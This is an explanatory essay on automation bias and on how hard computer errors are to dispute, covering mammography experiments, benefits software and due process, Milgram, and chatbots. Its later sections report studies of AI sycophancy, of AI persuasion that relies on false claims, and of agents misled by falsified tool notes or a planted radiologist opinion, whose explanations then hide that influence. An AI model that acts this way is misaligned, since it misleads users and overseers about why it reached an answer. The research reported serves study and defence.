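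An experiment with radiologists is hard to reconcile with the idea that expertise solves the problem. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had planted 12 wrong ones among the remaining 40. The radiologists' ratings were correct this often:

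| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If these rates held for the 50 errors in the earlier example, the most experienced group would miss about 27 and the least experienced about 40. The suggestions came from the researchers rather than an AI system, so the result does not depend on how good AI systems were in 2023.

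The gap between the two columns overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised some scores. The radiologists did not rate the mammograms without a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 difficult cases they would have got right alone. The experiment also didn't test advice from a human. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, whether physicians thought their advice came from an AI or a radiologist made no clear difference to their diagnoses, so a colleague's wrong rating might have misled these radiologists just as much.

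The 7% rate among pathology experts can't be compared directly with these much higher failure rates because the denominators differ. The 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. In the main part of the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so ratings that were wrong after a wrong suggestion made up about 16% of all readings in the most experienced group and 24% in the least experienced. These shares are still higher than 7%, but they include ratings that would have been wrong anyway, which Rosbach and colleagues left out.

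Experienced checkers seem less likely to accept a wrong output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans for bulges in the brain's arteries, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time on their own and 23.3% of the time with the AI. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. The nine readers were split across three levels of experience, so one unusual reader could account for much of a group's result. But Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI.

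Low motivation is less convincing as a general explanation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 online participants to decide whether to grant prisoners parole. By design, the AI's advice was right exactly half the time, so someone who ignored it would agree with it about 50% of the time. The participants agreed with it 58.9% of the time, and their accuracy was almost the same with the advice (59.4%) as without it (60.2%). These were laypeople with nothing at stake, yet the AI swayed them only modestly. Explaining the AI's possible ethnic bias did not significantly reduce how often they agreed with it. In the emissions experiment, offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, though the bonus may have been too small to matter.

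The mammography experiment shows that expertise isn't enough to catch wrong outputs, but no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' ratings, so it doesn't show how they would behave with a real patient. That requires trials in clinics, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In the largest, a Swedish screening programme randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two people. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload was 44% lower.

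That trial also gives some indication of how many omission errors went uncorrected. Cancers found between two screenings, which include those the readers missed, were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 in the other group. So a system in which the human check sometimes fails can still be better than the one it replaced, if the AI is accurate enough and catches cancers that people would have overlooked. But the wrong outputs are no easier to spot, and the better average does not help a woman whose cancer both the AI and the reader missed.

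Experts can also err by ignoring a computer that is right. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had been trained to use AI. Bengio and colleagues note that the size of automation bias depends on the task, the interface and how accountable the person is for the result. The medical studies fit that view better than they fit a simple contrast between experts and online workers.

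Ziadeh and Knoche are probably right that experiments with online workers exaggerate the bias among professionals at work. Experience lowers the risk, and so does output that is easy to verify. But an institution can't assume that its experts will catch most wrong outputs. To find out, it would have to plant errors of the kind that matter and count how many get through.

It would also have to repeat the measurement, because an expert's ability to find errors may decline as she gets used to the system. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. After it was introduced, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have caused the drop. If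 the AI did cause it, using the AI made these doctors worse at finding the growths that it misses.

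## Why a computer's claim is harder to dispute than a person's

When the person checking a computer's output lets an error through, the person it harms may be the only one who knows the output is wrong. If a man has paid a debt that the creditor's database still lists as unpaid, he knows the record is wrong, but he has to persuade someone to change it. In San Antonio Current's *Some people resist the digital life*, the columnist Aaron Delwiche describes this situation as "your word against that of the computer". He was writing about credit reports, a quarter of which contained errors serious enough for someone to be refused a loan, according to a survey he cites. Many credit bureaus accepted complaints only by post.

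Under the constitutional rule of due process, the US government must give people notice and a chance to present their case before it takes away their liberty or property. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), law professor Danielle Citron argued that automated government systems were undermining both safeguards. Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which works out who qualifies for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. Its programmers altered more than 900 rules when they turned them into code.

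Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's house and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, even during a short stay with a relative, and that status could increase her food stamps. A caseworker enters the facts, the system classifies her as not homeless, and the caseworker adopts the result.

The woman can't tell what went wrong. The caseworker may have misrecorded the stay with her sister, or the programmers may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. The program also made caseworkers enter whether a homeless person was a "beggar", which neither federal nor state policy called for, and the answer may have affected the result. She needs to know the cause to prepare her case. If the recorded facts are wrong, she should bring her sister as a witness, but if the rule is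 wrong, her sister's testimony won't help.

### Nobody present can explain the output

If the caseworker had made the decision herself, the woman could ask for her reasons. At a formal hearing, the woman could also cross-examine the caseworker, a right that US courts recognise in Medicaid disputes. Questions can show that a witness misremembered, guessed or held a grudge. But a caseworker who copied a result from a screen can testify only to what it showed, and the programmer who wrote the rule isn't at the hearing.

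An official who can't give a reason when asked looks as if she doesn't have one, but a computer's output doesn't lose credibility in the same way. Weggemans argues that people presume good reasons for it exist somewhere in the data, whether or not anyone produces them, and are therefore "persuaded in advance".

A clear written notice could partly make up for the missing witness, but Citron found that many notices were useless. The Colorado system displayed "Eligibility Denied" without showing whether the problem was income, a family relationship or living arrangements. In six months, one family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid.

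Some people received no notice. A federal system for tracing parents who owe child support mixed up people with similar names. If the wrong man never hears about the claim, a state can win a default judgment (a ruling against someone who did not respond) and then take money from his wages or revoke his driving licence. In one case the system identified the wrong man as owing $206,000, and he and his lawyer took more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake.

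### The system's owner holds the evidence

A customer who says a clerk miscounted her money can ask the clerk to count it again. To show that a program is wrong, she usually needs records that only its owner has. The most useful is an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. According to Citron, the designers of the Colorado system and a similar one in Texas could have included audit trails but chose not to, so even the agencies' staff could not trace an error. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) also lists the lack of audit trails as a reason people found it hard to challenge automated decisions.

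The code is often the vendor's property. Even if the vendor published it, the claimant would need an expert to read it. Citron quotes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who compared the task to finding one broken needle in a field of intact ones. Machine learning could make it harder still, because an expert can't look up the rule on homelessness in the code if nobody wrote it down. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules".

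US courts would probably not make the government pay for such an expert. They decide how much procedure the government owes someone by using a balancing test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh what the person stands to lose, and how much the extra procedure would reduce the risk of error, against what the procedure would cost. Citron argues that courts will misjudge this balance for software if they look at one claimant at a time.

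Hiring an expert for $50,000 can be worthwhile even when a claimant stands to lose only $3,000 in benefits, because the expert may find a wrong rule that affects many other people. If the rule would cost 1,000 others $3,000 each, correcting it saves them $3 million, so even a 5% chance of finding it is worth $150,000, or three times the expert's fee. Ordinary hearings don't have this advantage. If a court gives suspended pupils the right to a full hearing, schools must pay for another hearing with every suspension, whereas a corrected program costs almost nothing to use again. The argument is weaker if many claimants each demand an expert to look for the same fault, because only the first expert to find it adds much.

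Sometimes a system's owner has a good reason for secrecy. The US government won't tell people whether they are on its terrorist watch list, because a terrorist could use the information to avoid detection. But more than half of the tens of thousands of matches sent to the government's screening centre between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. Senator Edward Kennedy got his name cleared by appealing to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Robert Johnson, an Army major who shared his name with a man convicted in a bomb plot, filed repeated complaints, but officials still pulled him aside more than 15 times.

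### Staff who agree with the complaint may be unable to act

A claimant who convinces the clerk may still lose, because the software may prevent the clerk from acting on the claim. Weggemans distinguishes a computer's authority from coercion, where the code leaves no way to refuse. For example, a form that won't save until every box contains an approved answer constrains a sceptical clerk as much as a trusting one.

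In Colorado, some workers who believed claimants and wanted to help them had to enter false data to make the program produce the right result. These entries presumably made the files less reliable as evidence in any later dispute. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the program's faults. One faulty rule imposed an illegal income limit on women with breast or cervical cancer who received Medicaid, and it stayed in the system for about two years after a newspaper reported it.

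Staff also need time. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) found that a Colorado worker might have to go through 80 screens to process one moderately complex application, copying data between them by hand. The consulting firm Deloitte has maintained the software since 2018, according to Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), so a county worker who finds a wrong rule can't simply correct it.

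The European Union's AI Act tries to address this. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that the Act emphasises that people who oversee an AI system need authority as well as skills and training. Authority matters most to a claimant whose caseworker already agrees with her. A supervisor can also forbid exceptions without a computer, but a clerk with a paper form can at least write an explanation in the margin.

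### Blame lands on the nearest person

When a complaint succeeds, someone has to accept responsibility. The agency can blame the vendor, the vendor can point out that a caseworker approved the result, and the caseworker can say she followed the system.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame for a complex system's failure tends to fall on a person who had little control over the system. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because she absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

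Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps.

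In a headline less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the headline left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had known about the clogging for weeks. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote in its report that the accident would have been minor without "human failures."

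*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI companies can create the same situation by putting a "human in the loop", which shifts liability to users and contractors while the companies disclaim responsibility for harm. Someone can then successfully dispute an output without getting the system fixed. If an agency reprimands the caseworker and corrects one file, the faulty rule will produce the same result for the next applicant. The person blamed may also be the one complaining, as when the Post Office blamed sub-postmasters for shortfalls in its Horizon accounts.

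### Whose word counts

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her central example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury won't believe a Black defendant despite the evidence. In Fricker's view, this wrongs the speaker as someone who knows things, in addition to any harm the verdict causes.

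Not everyone who is disbelieved because of a computer record suffers this injustice. A hearing officer might think well of a claimant but greatly overestimate the computer's accuracy. Because the record contradicts the claimant's account, the more the officer trusts the record, the less she can believe the claimant. The claimant gets less credibility than she deserves, but because of a factual mistake about the machine rather than prejudice against her. Information about the system's error rate might correct that mistake. It would do less in a case that fits Fricker's definition, where the officer assumes that people on benefits cheat and might treat the output as confirmation.

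Existing law deals only slightly better with a prejudiced hearing officer than with one who trusts computers too much. Citron notes that US courts disqualify hearing officers mainly for a personal or financial connection to the case. Trusting computers too much is not such a connection, so a claimant can't have an officer replaced for it. Citron expects this trust to be common, but she infers that from research on people who operate automated systems, not from a study of hearings. The experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that an officer who regularly saw the system's mistakes would lose confidence in it.

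### How silence makes a system look reliable

Suppose an agency sends out 100,000 notices and 5% of them are wrong. That makes 5,000 wrong notices. If 4% of the people who receive one dispute it, the agency gets 200 justified complaints, and if half of those succeed, it corrects 100 notices. An agency that counts only corrected notices as errors will record an error rate of 0.1%, a fiftieth of the true rate:

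recorded error rate = true error rate × share who dispute × share who succeed = 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.001

The agency could halve its recorded error rate by making its complaint form so difficult that only 2% of the people it wrongs complete it. Recorded rates can also make a more accurate system look worse. If a second system has a true error rate of 2%, 30% of the people it wrongs complain, and 80% of those complaints succeed, its recorded rate is 0.48%. That is nearly five times the first system's recorded rate, although the second system's true error rate is less than half as high.

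The recorded rate can then affect the next hearing. Suppose that 0.5% of the people with correct notices complain too, which adds 475 complaints. About 30% of all complaints (200 of 675) are then justified, and an officer who knew this would look closely at each one. But if she believed that only 0.1% of notices were wrong, she would conclude from the same calculation that fewer than 1% of complaints were justified. She would probably reject more of them, lowering the recorded rate further. She could discover her mistake by noticing that 15% of complaints succeed, but only if she sees the totals.

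People who complain about computer errors often hear that nobody else has the problem, as sub-postmasters did when they reported trouble with Horizon. The person saying this may be lying or may sincerely believe it. If the 200 justified complaints reach 250 clerks at random, about 45% of the clerks will receive none. Someone who hears that she is the only one has reason to doubt her memory and may give up. She is unlikely to find the other 199 because only the agency has their names.

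Agencies can find hidden errors by checking a random sample instead of waiting for complaints. In the example, this check would find that about 50 of every 1,000 notices were wrong. When Colorado's state auditor sampled cases from the benefits system, 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases contained at least one error, though an error in a file doesn't always change the decision. Without such a check, errors can stay hidden for a long time. Gilman writes in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that in Michigan it took more than a decade of lawsuits and journalism to reveal the flaws in a system that accused people of unemployment fraud.

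Some errors also get more attention than others. Citron predicts that officials might study and fix the algorithm if the watch-list system missed a terrorist, but probably wouldn't if it flagged a four-year-old as a suspect. An airline did refuse to let a four-year-old boy board because of a match. Fixing only the errors that let terrorists through would tend to make the system flag more innocent people.

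### Obedience to a person and to a machine

Whether a computer's errors are harder to dispute than a person's depends partly on how people respond to human authority. The psychologist Stanley Milgram produced the best-known evidence on that.

In 1961 and 1962, Milgram asked volunteers to act as a "teacher" and punish a "learner" with electric shocks of up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. An experimenter told the volunteers to continue. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), a reanalysis of the whole series, reports that 26 of 40 volunteers in the first version continued to the end.

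The learner's objections often failed to stop participants. When he mentioned heart trouble at the start and protested about it later, 26 of 40 still went to the end. When he agreed to take part only if he could leave whenever he wanted, 16 of 40 went to the end. Evidently, people can ignore what a victim says even when no computer contradicts it.

In the standard version, the volunteer could hear the learner cry out from another room. Changing who gave the instructions, or who else was present, made a large difference:

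| Variation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version, experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter called away, leaving a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter away, instructions on a recording | 15 of 40 |
| Two experimenters who disagreed about stopping | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Someone else gave the shocks while the volunteer read the questions | 37 of 40 |

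(The first part of the session with two experimenters ended at 150 volts, so Haslam and colleagues counted obedience in the second part.)

None of these versions tested a computer. The recording comes closest, and fewer people obeyed it than obeyed an experimenter in the room. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine's instructions are more compelling than a person's. The recording may have produced slightly more obedience than no instructions, but with only 40 people in each group, the difference between 15 and 9 could be chance.

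The recording differs from an office computer, however, because nobody was watching the volunteer once the experimenter had gone. Even when no supervisor is in the room, an office system can log every case in which a clerk overrides it, and her manager can read the log the next day. So a clerk using a computer may not have the freedom the volunteer had when the experimenter was away.

Officials are also less likely to disagree with each other when they rely on a computer. A claimant refused by one official can try another, who may see the case differently. But if both officials read the same database, the second will find the same answer, which may look like independent confirmation. An institution could let a second system or an independent reviewer contradict the first, but it has to arrange this deliberately. Colleagues who refuse to accept the computer's answer can have a similar effect,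 although a clerk who thinks nobody else has noticed a problem won't know she has allies.

In the last version in the table, the volunteers did only part of the job while someone else gave the shocks, and nearly all of them took part to the end. A benefits office divides its work in a similar way. One person enters the facts, a program calculates the result, and another person may stop the payment. This effect doesn't depend on computers, but computers make it easy to divide a decision so that nobody feels they made it.

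Psychologists still dispute why Milgram's volunteers obeyed. His own explanation was an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. *Shock Treatment* (2015) argues against this, partly because historical research suggests that even Nazi officials such as Adolf Eichmann knew what they were doing and believed in it. A rival explanation, "engaged followership", is that people obey because they identify with the authority and its goals. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) replies that obedience was just as high when volunteers thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test instead of science. The dispute matters for offices because making a clerk personally responsible for each refusal might help if she has handed her responsibility to the system, but would help less if she refuses people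 because she is keen to catch cheats.

### Human decisions can be harder to check

Human officials lie, protect their colleagues and fail to write things down. Major Knight, for example, burned the true coordinates of the Cambodia raids. Officials who do explain a decision may give a reason they thought of afterwards. People also presumed that the office was right before there were computers. In 1974 a federal appeals court ruled that Illinois had to tell people why it was reducing their benefits, and the court was concerned that people tend to assume a government agency's action is correct. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* argues more generally that critics of automation should weigh the failures of machines against those of humans.

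Software also allows checks that are impossible with a person. An investigator could rerun the case of Citron's food stamp claimant without the stay at her sister's house. If the result changed from "not homeless" to "homeless", the investigator would know that the stay had caused the first result. A caseworker can't decide the same case again as if she had never seen it, and she may want to defend her first answer. After finding a wrong rule, the agency can search its past cases for everyone the rule affected, including the 96% in the earlier example who never complained.

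Uniform errors can also help claimants. A lawsuit in California alleged that the state's benefits system had cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people for not completing an annual renewal that no law required. If the allegation was right, one wrong rule explained all of the cancellations, and proving it once would help everyone affected. If hundreds of caseworkers had misread the law in different ways, lawyers would have needed to examine each case. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that individual challenges can expose errors that run through a whole system.

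All of these checks need logs, code or old case data, which belong to the owner. An agency that keeps good records and shares them could make its computer's decisions easier to dispute than a caseworker's. The agencies in Colorado and Texas lacked the records, so claimants faced uniform errors that they had no means to trace. Citron chose her cases because they went badly, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. A fair comparison would take similar wrong decisions by officials and by computers, and measure what share the people affected overturned, how long it took, and whether others with the same problem had their decisions corrected too.

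## Chatbots that give reasons and answer objections

The homeless woman in Citron's food stamp example could not question the program that classified her, and nobody at her hearing could explain its result. A chatbot can at least reply, using a language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. If the woman asked a benefits chatbot why she didn't count as homeless, it would state a rule, apply it to her two weeks at her sister's house and respond when she objected. These replies would help her only if the reasons indicated whether the answer was right, and if good objections changed the answer more often than bad ones.

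### Confident text as a sign of accuracy

A detailed, well-organised explanation from a person is some evidence that they know the subject, because most people who don't would struggle to write one. A language model can write fluent explanations for both right and wrong answers. To the extent that these read alike, the quality of the text is no evidence of whether the answer is right, for the same reason that the Pentagon database was no evidence of where the bombs fell.

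In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge whether a language model's answer is right. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and each participant estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right. The researchers also looked at the model's internal confidence, a probability that the program computes for its answer but doesn't normally display.

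Participants generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, and they were bad at telling which ones were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time, compared with only about 59–60% for participants' confidence and 50% for guessing.

Longer explanations made people more confident in a chatbot's answers but no better at spotting errors. Asking a chatbot to explain itself may therefore make a user more convinced of its answer even if it is wrong. People were less confident when the chatbot used phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence, people estimated more accurately whether its answers were right. Their own answers did not improve, presumably because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still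 doesn't know the right one.

The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. Someone used to asking chatbots easier questions could reasonably have expected them to do better. Today's models are also far more accurate, which should shrink the overestimate, but their remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to spot. Even a chatbot that reported its confidence honestly would have limits. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

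### Out-persuading expert humans

A chatbot that can argue may also persuade people when it is wrong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint that has since been revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, which went up to £1,000 for every group except the random online workers. One group consisted of debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours.

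| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

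In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The researchers measured accuracy with an automated system that extracted factual claims from the messages and checked them by web search. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). The fact-checking system presumably made some mistakes, which would make the measured correlation weaker than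 the true one, but a correlation this low still suggests that people were poor at noticing falsehoods.

The participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so respect for computers can't explain the AI's lead. Its unwarranted credibility came from something other than the labels used in the advice experiments. At two minutes per claim, checking the 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation would take 74 minutes.

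How hard it is to dispute a chatbot's false claim depends a lot on who the chatbot is talking to. The AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). A customer who remembers paying a bill might be hard to persuade otherwise, though the experiments covered opinions on policy rather than facts about a person's own life. A hearing officer has no memory of the payment, and could receive a long, well-argued case from the agency's software and two paragraphs from the customer.

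The effect also faded. Five to ten months later, 1.9 of the AI's original 12.9 points remained among the people who answered a follow-up survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fading may not help the customer much, because a hearing officer decides the case only once.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability to produce relevant arguments quickly can help people give up false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why. GPT-4 Turbo then replied with evidence against those reasons. The researchers reported that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect was still present two months later. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief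 in conspiracy theories*.

These figures should be read with caution because *Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the article. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, attributes it to reporting inconsistencies, including in how the researchers had applied their screening criteria. The researchers added correction data in September 2026, and the description of the study's public dataset, *Data from* (2024), now gives 2,044 believers in the main analyses, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract.

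Other papers also support the general finding. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that the effect persisted when the researchers disclosed the AI's persuasive goal, halved the length of its replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the approach to another set of beliefs in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, though their team includes all three of the original researchers.

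People who change their minds after talking to a chatbot don't seem to do so out of deference to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations also work when participants think the AI is human. Another study makes a stronger claim in its title, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

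So a computer that answers objections can make a false claim easier to dispute, if it has accurate facts to argue from. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. If a creditor connects a chatbot to a database that wrongly lists a debt as unpaid, the chatbot will probably argue that the debt is still owed.

People may not learn to judge such arguments for themselves either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found no lasting improvement in people's ability to tell true from false. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), chatbot conversations held soon after two crisis events reduced belief in conspiracy theories about those events, but in one of the experiments they did not make people less prone to conspiracy theories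 about a later mass shooting.

### Giving way when a user objects

Chatbots often drop an answer as soon as a user disagrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced it through 13 versions of openly available models. Every version with the later training that turns a model into an assistant abandoned answers when a user objected, while models trained only to predict text rarely did. If the objection named an alternative answer, most of the assistant models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

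Whether objecting does any good depends on how often it rescues a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model answered 66% of 1,000 questions correctly. After the challenge, with enough room to reason, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. About 147 wrong answers became right and about 90 right answers became wrong:

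change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × correction rate − accuracy × abandonment rate = 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 ≈ 0.057

The challenge therefore raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. But with the same two rates, a model that started at 90% would have fallen to about 82%, because it would have had many more right answers to lose. A model that started at 76% would have stayed there. The challenge did not help when the replies were too short for the model to finish reasoning.

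*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found less benefit from objecting without supplying an answer. One small model had repeated 81 trivia errors when asked again. Asking further fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Stating the correct answer fixed 75–95%, depending on the wording, but stating a plausible *wrong* answer also turned many right answers into wrong ones. Tran and Lee used different models and kinds of question, and their results may differ because a model can correct a slip by thinking again but can't recall a fact it never learned.

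Models vary a lot in how often they give in to an objection. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models on questions they could reliably answer, and an objection with no content changed their answers 0.8%, 10.7% and 38.6% of the time. Newer and larger models are sycophantic too. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, and found that sycophancy builds up during a conversation, with 94% of the failures coming after the first reply. A prompt telling the models to stick to facts reduced sycophancy but made them more likely to withhold support from users who deserved it. Even without that prompt, Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophancy and the highest rate of withholding deserved support.

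A chatbot that gives way to true and false objections alike doesn't do much for a person with a valid complaint, even though it seems the opposite of a computer that is always right. Its agreement is little evidence that an objection is true. An agency would also have good reason not to let such a chatbot change its records, since people could persuade it to cancel valid debts as well as false ones. The customer might then get an apology and the same bill. An official who already disbelieves the customer could get the same chatbot to agree with them too.

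Users who are wrong may not realize it even when a chatbot corrects them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models tend to bury corrections among affirming phrases, and that a correction's wording affects how well it works.

### AI systems that defer to other machines

Institutions increasingly use AI agents, which can operate other software, and one obvious use is checking another program's output. An agent can still follow a wrong output, much as people do, even though it doesn't get tired or fear its manager.

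Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 medical images. Each agent first answered a yes-or-no question from the image alone. It then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool that it could choose to use or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and answered again. The table shows how often the agents abandoned an answer that had been right:

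| Model | False finding from the tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The newer models mostly resisted the tool's false finding, although Sonnet 5's result looks better than it should because it never used the tool in seven of its cases and so never saw the finding. None of the four resisted the radiologist's supposed opinion. The tool returned structured data at the agent's request, whereas the radiologist's sentence appeared in the conversation like a message from a user. The difference may therefore reflect sycophancy again, rather than greater trust in people than in machines. The study was also a small pilot that covered far fewer than the 251 cases planned.

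The agents' explanations usually did not show that the false opinion had influenced them. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally curved diaphragm and no sign of overinflated lungs. After reading the false opinion, it described a flattened diaphragm and overinflated lungs. According to an AI judge that labelled the explanations, agents that switched to a wrong answer almost never mentioned any conflict and usually cited the image as their reason. A patient who asked why the system had reached its conclusion would get a detailed account of the image, with no clue that the error came from the false opinion.

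Computer code allows a larger test, because the agent can check a claim against the code itself. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked 11 model configurations from four companies to look for security flaws in software. They also gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, but falsified some of the notes. A false assurance reported a safety check that the code lacked, and a false alarm reported that an existing check was missing.

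False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. For one DeepSeek model they raised it from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances were more harmful, cutting that model's detection of real flaws from 75% to 64%, and detection in the two worst-affected models by 19 percentage points. The DeepSeek model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. Human checkers also find a false alarm easier to check than an omission.

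The model could find the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of these assurances, about the same as for false alarms (79%). Showing it the refuted claims before it gave its verdict raised its detection rate on new code from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance. Merely rewording the notes as claims to verify seemed very effective at first, but a repeat test did not confirm the result.

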